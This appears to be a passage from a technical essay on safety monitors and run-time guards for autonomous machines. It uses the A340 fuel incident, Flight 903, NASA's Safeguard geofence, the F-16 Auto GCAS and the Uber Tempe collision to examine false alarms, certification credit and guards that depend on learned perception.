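The formula leaves out the cost of correct alarms. A correct alarm turns a dangerous malfunction into a loss of function, which someone still has to deal with. The flying software loses control once in 1,000 hours, and each time the monitor catches this, the drone comes down by parachute. At $10,000 a descent, this costs about $10 an hour, far more than both kinds of monitor failure combined.

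### The suppressed fuel warning on G-VATL

An apparent attempt to avoid false alarms led to a missed intervention in the Airbus A340 fuel emergency of February 2005. Barnett (2007) gives the official British account in *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL*. The aircraft was carrying 293 passengers from Hong Kong to London. The healthier of its two fuel computers was supposed to keep moving fuel from the centre, tail and outer tanks into the four inner tanks that fed the engines.

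About three hours after take-off, the computer in charge could no longer command the pumps and valves. The other computer could still send data but probably had a worse health level, so it did not take over. The engines then burned only the fuel already in the inner tanks. The pilots should have received a series of warnings.

| Time (UTC) | What should have triggered a warning, or what happened |
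|---|---|
| 19:34 | Automatic fuel transfer stops |
| 19:41 | No fuel moves from the centre tank to the first engine's tank |
| 01:28 | No fuel moves forward from the tail tank |
| 02:28 | No fuel moves in from the outer tanks |
| 02:58 | The first engine's tank falls below 1,000 kg |
| 03:28 | That tank is empty, and the engine soon loses power |

No warning appeared, because every warning had to come from the computer in charge, and its data lines had failed too. The pilots looked at the fuel page six times between about 21:00 and 03:02, never for longer than about 12 seconds. The reading would have stayed green even if a tank were empty, because the same computer controlled the change to amber.

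Two other safeguards failed. Each fuel computer contained a checking processor that should have shut the computer down when a low-fuel warning did not go out, but a programming error in the installed software prevented it from doing so. A separate device measured the fuel and sent a back-up signal when between 704 and 840 kg remained, but the flight warning computer discarded the signal because one fuel computer was still sending data. At the rate the engine was burning fuel, the signal would have given the pilots 20 to 25 minutes of warning.

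The aircraft had more than 25 tonnes of fuel on board when the pilots discovered the problem. Twelve minutes after the first tank emptied, a second engine began to lose power. The commander opened the valves connecting the tanks, and the engine recovered. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers ignored the back-up signal to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer had more sensors and could judge the fuel level better. This reduced false alarms but increased M1 in their bound, because the back-up warning now depended on the main system.

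False alarms had also changed how people reacted to faults. Inside each fuel computer, one processor gave commands and another checked them, but their clocks drifted apart and the checker reported faults that did not exist. In the three months before the incident, fault messages appeared on 39% of the airline's A340-600 flights and on 45% of flights by G-VATL, which had roughly one affected flight for every 16 hours in the air. The airline told crews they did not have to log an isolated fault that cleared after one reset. Barnett found that crews effectively disregarded such faults once they had tried the reset. On the incident flight, the pilots were not particularly concerned when a reset of one computer failed.

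When alarms go to a person, frequent false ones make that person more likely to ignore a real one, so a higher false-alarm rate also leads to more missed interventions. The risk formula omits this effect because it counts the harm from each false alarm separately. Littlewood and Rushby consider a false alarm about fuel fairly harmless because the pilots would only follow a troubleshooting procedure. The airline's experience suggests that this is true only while such alarms are rare.

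Airbus responded by connecting the back-up device so that the warning computer could accept a low-fuel signal from either source. The European Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive* (2006) covers modifications to the fuel control system and the warning computer. European rules already required a low-fuel warning on helicopters and many small aeroplanes, but not on large airliners. Barnett recommended that large aircraft have a low-fuel warning independent of the fuel control and measuring systems.

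### The blank displays on Flight 903

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 bound for Miami, slowed after levelling off and stalled at 16,000 feet. It rolled steeply left and right and fell more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously injured. The main flight displays disappeared for two or three seconds during the upset, "when the situation was at its gravest", according to the first officer.

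The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, explained the loss in a letter to the aviation regulator. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), the computers that drew the displays checked incoming data for implausibly fast changes. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, a computer would reset and test itself for several seconds. The flight recorder showed that the aircraft really had rolled that fast, so the data were correct, and the check worked as designed. Littlewood and Rushby describe the reset as one of a data bus, not the display computers, but in both accounts the monitor treated a violent manoeuvre as faulty data.

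NTSB (1997) attributes the accident to the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and then to use the proper stall recovery technique. The blank displays did not cause the upset, but the reset left the pilots with only their standby instruments during the recovery.

Airbus told the NTSB that nobody had previously reported such a reset during an upset. Thousands of hours of routine flying would therefore have supported a very low false-alarm rate without showing that this kind of false alarm occurs when the aircraft is rolling violently, which is when the pilots most need the displays. Littlewood and Rushby's formula allows for this by using the worst-case cost of a false alarm, because what matters is the cost at the moment the alarm occurs, not at an average moment in the flight.

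The NTSB wanted Airbus to change the software to prevent unreliable-data resets during an upset, and airlines to warn pilots about the problem until then. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could build a much better monitor within that subsystem, and suggest changing the architecture instead. Designers could, for example, attach a checksum to each message, a number that shows whether the data changed in transit. A checksum would detect corrupted data without any judgement about how fast an aircraft can roll. It would not detect a sensor that measured the roll wrongly, so designers would still have to compare several sensors.

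Designers could also reduce the harm from a false alarm. If the captain's and first officer's displays never reset at the same time, a mistaken reset would still leave one pilot with full instruments.

### Choosing what to check

Even a perfect monitor is only as useful as the property it checks. Littlewood and Rushby take that property from the safety case, which they also use to define perfection, rather than from the software's detailed requirements, because critical software usually meets those requirements even when they are wrong. Software tools can generate a monitor from a formally stated property, but people still have to choose the property.

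For the A340, they suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks. In Barnett's timeline, the first engine's tank fell below 17,200 kg, the level at which fuel should have started to arrive, at 19:41, while the centre tank still held 5,312 kg. An alarm then would have come almost eight hours before the engine stopped. The fuel computers already made this check, but the warning depended on the computer that had failed. The separate device, which measured the fuel independently, needed to check the distribution, but it checked only for a low level.

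The drone's tilt is also an imperfect sign of a loss of control. A drone may sink out of control while staying level, and a gust may tilt a healthy drone past 60 degrees. Suppose the monitor's program is perfect, so it acts whenever the tilt passes its threshold and never otherwise. The table uses invented figures for how well three thresholds identify a loss of control. It keeps FA at 10⁻³ per hour and the cost of a missed intervention at $1 million.

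| Threshold | Losses of control missed | False alarms per hour | Hourly cost, false alarm $10,000 | Hourly cost, false alarm $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.5% | 10⁻³ | $15 | $1,005 |
| 60° | 2% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | $20 | $40 |
| 75° | 10% | 10⁻⁷ | $100 | $100 |

The lowest threshold costs the least if false alarms have minor consequences, but the middle one does if the consequences are serious. At 60 degrees, the errors that arise because tilt is a poor indicator of loss of control cost at least $20 an hour. The monitor's own possible faults cost $1.21 an hour in the original example, so proving the program more thoroughly would save very little.

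Littlewood and Rushby considered including this fit in the monitor's probability of perfection, but rejected the idea. Perfection doesn't vary between occasions, but the fit does. Tilt is a good sign of trouble when the drone tumbles and a poor one when it sinks while level, and sensors work better on some occasions than others. The fit is therefore part of reliability, which measures how often the property gives the right answer.

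A monitor is thus perfect if it responds correctly to the stated property, "tilt above 60 degrees", rather than to the loss of control itself. This is narrower than Littlewood and Rushby's general definition, which is based on the properties that engineers should have written down. The bound on missed interventions therefore needs another term for losses of control that the stated property doesn't cover. If the property misses 2% of losses of control, a perfect monitor still misses 2 × 10⁻⁵ interventions an hour, 20 times the FA × PB1 in the example.

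That 2% has to be the proportion among the flying software's actual failures. Developers cannot make a drone tumble in calm air, measure the proportion there and multiply it by FA, because the conditions that make the software fail may also make tilt a poor sign of failure. Ice on the propellers might make the software fail and also make the drone sink without tilting. The same dependence prevents engineers from multiplying the failure rates of two fallible channels. The possibility of a perfect monitor removes that problem for the monitor's program, but not for the property it checks.

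### What aircraft rules allow

Certification rules already give developers credit for pairing a system with a monitor. ARP4754, a guideline for developing civil aircraft systems, uses the same levels as the software guidelines, and Level A is the most demanding. Littlewood and Rushby report that ARP4754 suggests a Level C operational channel and a Level A monitor can together form a Level A system.

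A later draft set out the options in more detail. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008), a presentation by a Boeing engineer who worked on the draft, explains them. If a failure would be catastrophic, developers may build one independent part to Level A, or two to Level B, with any others no lower than Level C. The parts must have different requirements to count as independent in function, and different designs to count as independent in design. Developers must still integrate the whole to Level A.

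The latest revision, ARP4754B, is SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* reports that it keeps the core principles of the previous revision. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* reports that the companion guideline on safety assessment, released at the same time, has an appendix on assigning levels.

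The bound gives a rough test of this credit, using the failure rates that Rushby associates with the levels. The table shows the highest probability of a critical fault that the monitor can have if the pair is to reach Level A's 10⁻⁹ per hour with no shared equipment.

| Operational channel | Monitor | FA, per hour | Largest PB1 that gives 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level C | Level A | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
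| Level B | Level B | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² |

These two values are the ends of the range that Littlewood and Rushby call credible. The first pair requires the best value in that range, and neither pair allows for M1 or for a property that fits imperfectly. The credit is therefore reasonable for a very simple monitor with its own sensors. It is harder to justify for a large Level A program, which may meet every objective of the guidelines and still be too complex for anyone to be 99.99% sure it is perfect. The draft does favour simplicity in one respect, by letting developers treat a simple device as Level A if they can test or analyse it completely.

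This comparison assigns numbers to levels, which certification rules avoid. Beland lists improper links between probabilities and levels among the problems the revision was meant to solve. For development errors, EASA translates a target such as "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process. An assessor can use the bound to work out what they would have to believe for the credit to be sound, but meeting a level does not justify those beliefs.

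Beland also describes a danger in combining levels repeatedly. If Level A can be replaced by two Level B parts, and each of those by two Level C parts, four Level C parts would seem to add up to Level A. The draft forbids this by requiring each further division to meet the rule for the original catastrophic failure. The drafters also denied endorsing N-version programming and said that two Level B parts do not easily make a Level A function.

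Under the aircraft rules, no part may have a lower level than its own worst effect requires, so a monitor whose false alarm could by itself be catastrophic needs Level A, whatever the operational channel does. The bound is at least as strict. If FB is 10⁻³ per hour, a target of 10⁻⁹ requires a PB2 of 10⁻⁶, well outside the credible range. If PB2 is 10⁻⁴, FB would have to be 10⁻⁵, and supporting that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours without a false alarm. With the alarm disconnected, 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could accumulate these hours in a year, but Flight 903 suggests that few of those hours would include a violent upset.

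### What car rules allow

The car standard ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) has a similar rule called *ASIL decomposition*. Automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the most demanding. Developers may split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, built to C and A, B and B, or D and QM (ordinary quality management, with no ASIL). Each element must be able to satisfy the original safety requirement alone. If one element is a safety mechanism for the other, the standard recommends giving the mechanism the higher level.

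The division into D and QM is less strict than the aircraft rule, which requires at least Level C for the operational channel when a failure would be catastrophic. It is attractive for a function that developers cannot verify, because they can concentrate on the monitor. But ordinary quality management does not establish a value for FA. If the function fails dangerously once in 100 hours and PB1 is 10⁻³, the bound on missed interventions is 10⁻⁵ per hour even with no shared equipment. The standard's target for random hardware failures at ASIL D is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Reaching 10⁻⁸ would require a PB1 of 10⁻⁴ and an FA of 10⁻⁴, and developers would need about 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure to support that FA with 95% confidence.

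In the divisions into C and A or B and B, both elements may be complex enough to contain faults. The bound then does not apply, and the developers' case depends on showing that the elements rarely fail together. Developers can look for shared causes of failure, such as common sensors or software, but this cannot rule out that some situations are hard for both elements.

Decomposition also doesn't reduce false alarms. If a monitor brakes hard when the motorway ahead is clear, the car behind may hit the vehicle, so developers have to treat unnecessary braking as a hazard with its own ASIL. A monitor that can apply the brakes without another element's agreement has to meet that level alone.

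## Autonomous machines whose guards need no machine learning

The drone's geofence can get all the information it needs from conventional instruments and stored data, so it doesn't need machine learning to perceive or to act. Bloomfield and Rushby call a machine *assuredly guarded* if engineers can verify its guard by conventional means and the guard uses no machine learning. They call it *unassuredly guarded* if the guard depends on machine learning, usually to recognise the machine's surroundings.

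The strongest claims are possible only for assuredly guarded machines, because the bound pA × pB helps only if the guard has a good chance of being perfect. Nobody expects a neural network to interpret every scene correctly, so a guard that relies on one has a pB close to 1, and the bound is then hardly lower than the primary system's failure probability. Such a guard may still prevent many accidents, but its developers would have to show how often it fails together with the primary system.

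Bloomfield and Rushby say that whether a guard needs machine learning depends on the information it requires. A guard needs a picture of its immediate surroundings and rules for how things move. People can write and check the rules of motion for a drone or a car. For a geofence, a navigation system supplies the picture, because the picture contains only the drone's own position. Bloomfield and Rushby think many robots could have a "virtual cage" of this kind.

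### Keeping a machine inside a safe region

Engineers call the general technique *run-time assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The first contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The second, called the *safe set*, contains only the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules forever. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the first set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid the wall.

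The safe set depends on the *backup controller*, the simple program that takes over in an emergency. At 20 metres per second, the drone needs 50 metres to brake, so it is safe if it is at least that far from the boundary. If the backup controller could brake only half as hard, the drone would need 100 metres.

The guard lets the primary system fly until the machine is about to leave the safe set, and then switches to the backup controller. The proof that the machine stays safe covers the check, the switch and the backup controller, but not the primary system, so developers can retrain the primary system without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary system. One reason is that if the primary system fails ten times as often, the product pA × pB in the bound is ten times as large.

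The backup manoeuvre has to end in a state the machine can maintain. A car can stop, and a drone can hover until its battery runs low and it has to land. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

Engineers can work out the safe set for a simple machine in advance as a formula. If the machine is complicated, the guard can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre many times a second and switch to it while the simulation still ends safely. This is often the only practical method, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. It also checks the path only at separate moments, so it could miss a brief departure from safe conditions between them.

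In the *Simplex architecture*, a guard hands control completely to a simple backup. Lui Sha and two colleagues presented it in 1998 as a way to use commercial software in highly reliable systems. A newer kind of guard, a filter, changes the primary system's command only as much as safety requires. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one on VISTA, an F-16 used for research. The filter interferes less than a complete handover does, but it has to solve an optimisation problem during flight, which gives its developers more to verify.

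### Where the geofence must act

The geofence described earlier takes over 65 metres from the boundary, which is right for a drone flying at 20 metres per second. At any other speed v, the distance is

v² / (2 × 4) + 0.6v + 3 metres.

The terms are the braking distance, the distance flown before braking begins and the receiver's error. The table also shows how much of a square field 200 metres wide is left for flying in any direction at each speed.

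| Speed (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Flight before braking (m) | Sensor error (m) | Guard acts at (m) | Usable share of field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 | 4.7 | 91% |
| 8 | 8 | 4.8 | 3 | 15.8 | 71% |
| 20 | 50 | 12 | 3 | 65 | 12% |
| 25 | 78.1 | 15 | 3 | 96.1 | 0.2% |

A geofence that adjusts its distance to the drone's speed wastes much less space than one that always acts at 65 metres, but it also depends on measuring that speed accurately. If it reads 19 metres per second when the drone is flying at 20, it acts at 59.5 metres, and the drone may end up 5.5 metres outside.

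Braking also requires working motors and a working flight controller. A guard that cuts the power needs little more than a relay, but the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring wind and air resistance, a drone flying horizontally at 20 metres per second travels another 49 metres while falling from a height of 30 metres, and 99 metres while falling from 120. Cutting the power also destroys the drone and, at the greater height, the guard has to act much earlier.

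### NASA's Safeguard

Many commercial drones have a geofence, but it usually runs on the autopilot's computer and uses the autopilot's sensors, so a single fault can disable both the autopilot and the geofence. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a separate device that NASA's Langley Research Center developed to avoid this. The paper calls this design a Simplex architecture.

Safeguard continually estimates how far the drone could travel if it lost power, and sets a *terminate boundary* that far inside the real limit. A *warning boundary* lies further in, at a distance the operator can adjust. When the drone crosses the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still turn the drone round. If the drone crosses the terminate boundary, Safeguard signals a separate mechanism that cuts the power or opens a parachute.

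The drastic response is needed less often because the autopilot can turn back first. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar arrangement in nuclear plants, where a limitation system acts to keep the reactor running within safe limits so that the shutdown system is seldom needed.

In one set of flight tests, the NASA team disconnected Safeguard's outputs and flew a drone back and forth across a boundary. Safeguard gave no false alarms and missed no crossings. In another test, a drone flew at 8 metres per second towards a road junction that was off limits. The autopilot backed away at the first warning, then approached twice more and received a warning each time. When the team made the autopilot ignore warnings, the terminate signal brought the drone down before it reached the junction. To spare the drones, the team had this signal trigger a landing in many tests instead of cutting the power,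 so those flights did not show how far an unpowered drone would travel.

As the three attempts at the junction show, flying software that keeps retrying can place several demands on the guard in one short flight. An assessor who counts only flights will underestimate how often the guard has to act.

Safeguard has to decide whether a point lies inside a polygon. One of its methods draws a ray from the point and counts how many edges the ray crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues report in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that the Safeguard team used a proof tool to show that the test for a single crossing is correct, and did the same for many other functions. The team did not prove the whole method correct. Doing so would probably amount to proving the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed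 curve divides the plane into an inside and an outside, and is much harder to prove than it looks.

The proofs also assume infinitely precise numbers, but a computer rounds them. The team therefore compared the code with the specification at 200 points for each of 500 polygons. Wherever the two disagreed, the team checked that the point was very close to an edge. An error that small should do no harm if the safety margin is several metres.

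The larger gaps were outside the proofs. The prototype used ordinary commercial hardware, and the team still had to improve its estimate of how far a drone travels without power, especially in wind. It was considering whether to allow for the worst wind in the forecast or forbid take-off above a certain wind speed.

Later NASA work describes a guard that covers more hazards than a geofence. In Ancel (2024), a highly assured system monitors an unassured commercial one for loss of navigation, loss of the control link, nearby obstacles and loss of control, and then chooses among several responses. However, every added function makes it harder to believe that the guard has no faults.

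### The F-16's ground-collision system

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

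In Auto GCAS, the primary system is a human pilot, but the guard works as it would for learned software. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS uses no machine learning.

Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a cautious guard would keep taking control from pilots who were in no danger. Hobbs and colleagues report requirements that the system do no harm and not interfere with the pilot. According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), engineers generally agree that an intervention is *nuisance-free* if it is "timely and aggressive". Auto GCAS acts only after the point at which a pilot would have pulled up, and then pulls up hard.

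The hard pull lets the guard take over later, as a simplified calculation shows. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots loses about 320 metres before levelling out if its path curves upward with an acceleration of four times gravity. At twice gravity it loses about 630 metres, so a gentler system would have to take over at about twice the height, where many pilots would still be flying normally. Starting later leaves less room for error in the guard's own measurements.

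Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research on the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to Air Combat Command, the tests that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If these recoveries had been a random sample of real emergencies, we could be 95% confident that the failure probability was below about 1.8 × 10⁻³. But the tests were planned, and a pilot who has lost consciousness may leave the aircraft in a stranger position than a test pilot would choose.

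*Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that between 1992 and 2004 the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which an F-16 under control flew into the ground, killing 24 people. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System entered service in autumn 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* cites an earlier projection that it would save 11 F-16s and nine pilots over the remaining life of the fleet.

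These saves are strong evidence that the guard is worth having, but they do not establish its failure probability, because the count leaves out any emergencies in which it did not act. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents. As with the drone's tilt monitor, an assessor would learn more from studying the 2% of accidents it cannot prevent than from further proofs about the code.

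The F-35 received the system in 2019. The US Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Israel will soon fit the system to its F-16s, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports.

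### What the drone's numbers would need behind them

Suppose the drone carries a guard like Safeguard and its developers want to use Littlewood and Rushby's suggested figures. The table shows the evidence they would need.

| Quantity | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flying software's failure probability, PA | 10⁻³ | About 3,000 realistic arrivals at the boundary without a failure, and a new run after each update |
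| Probability that the guard is imperfect, PB | 10⁻² | Proofs of the position check and the stopping rule, tests of the sensors and cut-off on the real drone, and enforced limits on wind and speed |
| Probability of a shared fault, C | 10⁻⁵ | Independent checks of the boundary data and the safety requirement, and a position source that does not depend on satellites |

For a drone that reaches its boundary twice an hour, these values give the earlier limit of 4 × 10⁻⁵ escapes per hour. Dill and colleagues treat a geofence failure as potentially catastrophic, and this rate is 40,000 times the maximum allowed for a catastrophic failure in an airliner. This rate may be acceptable over empty farmland, where most escapes would hurt nobody, but not over a crowd.

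Safeguard's published proofs and tests cover only part of the second row. An assessor would still need evidence about the hardware and about stopping in wind before accepting a PB of 10⁻², and could not accept 10⁻⁴.

The third row is the hardest, mainly because of satellite navigation. Giving the guard its own receiver protects against a broken receiver, but both receivers still use the same satellites. A tall building can block or reflect the signals, and a jammer can drown them out for both receivers. Suppose that near buildings both receivers give badly wrong positions on one arrival in 1,000. If the drone escapes each time, the flying software and guard together fail about as often as the flying software would alone, however good the guard's code is.

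The NASA team therefore designed Safeguard to accept a second source of position, and tested it with a network of ground radio transmitters. A guard with two sources can treat any serious disagreement between them as an emergency. It then misses a wrong position only if both sources are wrong in the same way, but an error in either can cause a false alarm. If each source makes a serious error once every 100 hours, a guard that cuts the power whenever they seriously disagree will bring the drone down needlessly about once every 50 hours.

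### Standards and regulators

Standards bodies have begun to recommend this kind of guard. The standard ASTM F3269 covers unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes the 2021 edition and the one before it as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance. The paper considers run-time assurance the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

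ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, distinguishes using conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment from using AI inside the safety function itself. Only the first arrangement can produce an assuredly guarded machine.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety arguments for Britain's defence laboratory that divide a safety monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The drone's geofence is a behaviour guard. Its proof assumes that the wind stays below a limit, so the drone also needs something like an environment guard to keep it on the ground when the wind is too strong.

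Aviation regulators are also working on rules for the learned components. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Better evidence about the flying software would lower PA, but a developer who wants a much stronger claim for the whole drone would still need a guard.

For small drones, regulators have mostly relied on restricting where they fly. The American rules of 2016 keep them below 400 feet and within the operator's sight unless the operator has an exemption. Dill and colleagues propose that regulators could relax some of the other requirements if a verified geofence keeps a drone away from people and other aircraft. Developers could then use a cheap autopilot, because they would need aviation-grade evidence only for the geofence.

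### Making the task simpler

Engineers can sometimes make a verifiable guard possible by changing the machine's task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus. It needs machine learning to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles on a public road, but it can avoid this need by running on its own isolated track, where there should be none.

The shuttle's guard then needs only the speed and the distance to the end of the clear section of track. If the shuttle travels at 8 metres per second and brakes gently at 1 metre per second squared, with the same delays and sensor error as the drone, the guard must act about 40 metres before that point. Markers along the track could supply the position, so the shuttle would not depend on satellites either.

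But the claim depends on the track staying clear. A guard that cannot detect pedestrians will not stop for a child who climbs the fence. If someone gets onto the track once in 10,000 journeys, the operator has to count that risk separately, however good the guard's proof is. Much of the safety evidence would then concern fences, gates and crossings instead of software.

Operators can make similar compromises with drones. The studies behind Safeguard considered crop work over uninhabited fields and rural deliveries along uninhabited corridors. Lowering the drone's speed limit from 20 to 8 metres per second increases the usable part of the 200-metre field from 12% to 71%, but the drone takes two and a half times as long to cross it.

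These restrictions remove some of the reasons for using a learned system. A delivery drone that stays over empty land cannot reach a customer in a city. A shuttle on its own track cannot take passengers to their doors, and the land and fences cost money. A conventional program could probably drive such a shuttle, as automatic trains already show.

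## When the guard must rely on learned perception

Unlike the drone's geofence, a self-driving car's guard on a public road needs the positions of pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. The car's computers have to work these out from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), generally using machine learning.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a machine's picture of its immediate surroundings the *local model*. For a car, it includes the road layout, the traffic signals, and the positions and likely intentions of everyone nearby. The *domain model* contains the rules for how these things behave, covering braking distances, tyre friction and human reaction times. People can write and check the domain model, but learned perception software has to build the local model.

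### A verified check on a wrong picture

Suppose the driving software proposes to continue at 20 metres per second, and a conventional program, the *action guard*, checks whether this is safe. The guard takes people's positions from the local model, uses the domain model to predict their movements over the next few seconds, and brakes if the car would hit someone. Developers could prove that the guard never approves a collision *in the local model*. But if the perception software has missed a pedestrian, she is not in the local model, and the guard may approve driving into her even though it is working correctly.

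Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several published designs. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the Safety Force Field are sets of rules for avoiding dangerous situations, and REDriver checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic law. All three check actions using the same local model as the driving software.

The bound pA × pB assumes that little equipment connects the two channels. A shared local model breaks this premise, because both channels then depend on the whole perception system. Suppose perception misses a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters. When the picture is right, the driving software still chooses a dangerous action in one encounter in 1,000, and the action guard has a 10⁻³ probability of being imperfect. The bound is then

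10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

Without the guard, the total would be about 1.1 × 10⁻³, so the guard is worth having. But a proof that reduced the guard's probability of imperfection, pB, to 10⁻⁶ would lower the total only to 1.00 × 10⁻⁴. Counting perception as part of the guard does not help either, because pB is then close to 1.

### Situations that look the same

A guard with its own sensors doesn't rely on a shared picture of the world, but its sensors may not distinguish a dangerous situation from a harmless one. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) prove what such a guard can safely do. Their example is a software agent that helps someone renew a passport, but the theorem applies to any guard that learns about the world only through observations.

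Let R be the set of situations that could arise, and let A(w) be true if the proposed action is acceptable in situation w. A guard is *sound* if it never accepts an unacceptable action. The most permissive sound guard accepts an action, given an observation o, only if

A(w) is true for every w in R that would produce o.

A guard that accepts anything more is unsound. A sound guard can avoid all false alarms only if situations that call for different decisions always produce different observations. In the passport example, the user edits the form and nothing records the edit. Alglave and Cousot point out that further computation on the old record cannot reveal the edit, so the guard needs another observation.

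Suppose a car's guard has only a simple radar, which detects something stationary ahead. It could be a stopped car, a metal sign above the road or a drinks can. Continuing would be acceptable for the sign or the can but disastrous for the stopped car. The radar can't distinguish them, so a sound guard has to brake for all three. If the radar detects ten such objects an hour and one in 10,000 is a real obstacle, the guard brakes needlessly about ten times an hour to prevent one collision every 1,000 hours. If the developers made the guard ignore stationary objects, it would never brake for a stopped car.

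A sound guard must also allow for obstacles its sensors cannot detect yet. It can accept a speed only if the car could stop within the distance the sensors show to be clear. The table assumes a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| Distance known to be clear | Highest speed a sound guard accepts |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 76 mph |
| 50 m | 52 mph |
| 30 m | 39 mph |
| 5 m, beside parked vans that might hide a pedestrian | 12 mph |

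Human drivers often pass parked vans faster than 12 mph because they assume that nobody will step out. Developers can make the same assumption by removing the situation where someone steps out from R. Alglave and Cousot prove that a larger R can only reduce what the guard accepts, so a smaller R may allow normal driving. The guard is then sound only while the assumption holds, and the developers need evidence of how often the assumption fails. Nobody can list every situation that belongs in R for a public road.

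### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

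| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
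| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so in Alglave and Cousot's terms, Uber had left this situation out of R.

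The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the car to avoid it within Uber's limits on braking. The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. This concern was reasonable, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the car from behind, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

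After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that could prevent a collision, not just make one less severe. It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

An accurate prediction only slightly earlier would have let the car stop in time. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within both limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was still about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before the impact.

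A person in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene in emergencies, but she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system with its own radar and camera, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and all 20 cases were versions of one crossing, so the result is weak evidence of the system's general reliability.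 But it suggests that an imperfect guard with its own perception might have saved her life. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while Uber's software was driving.
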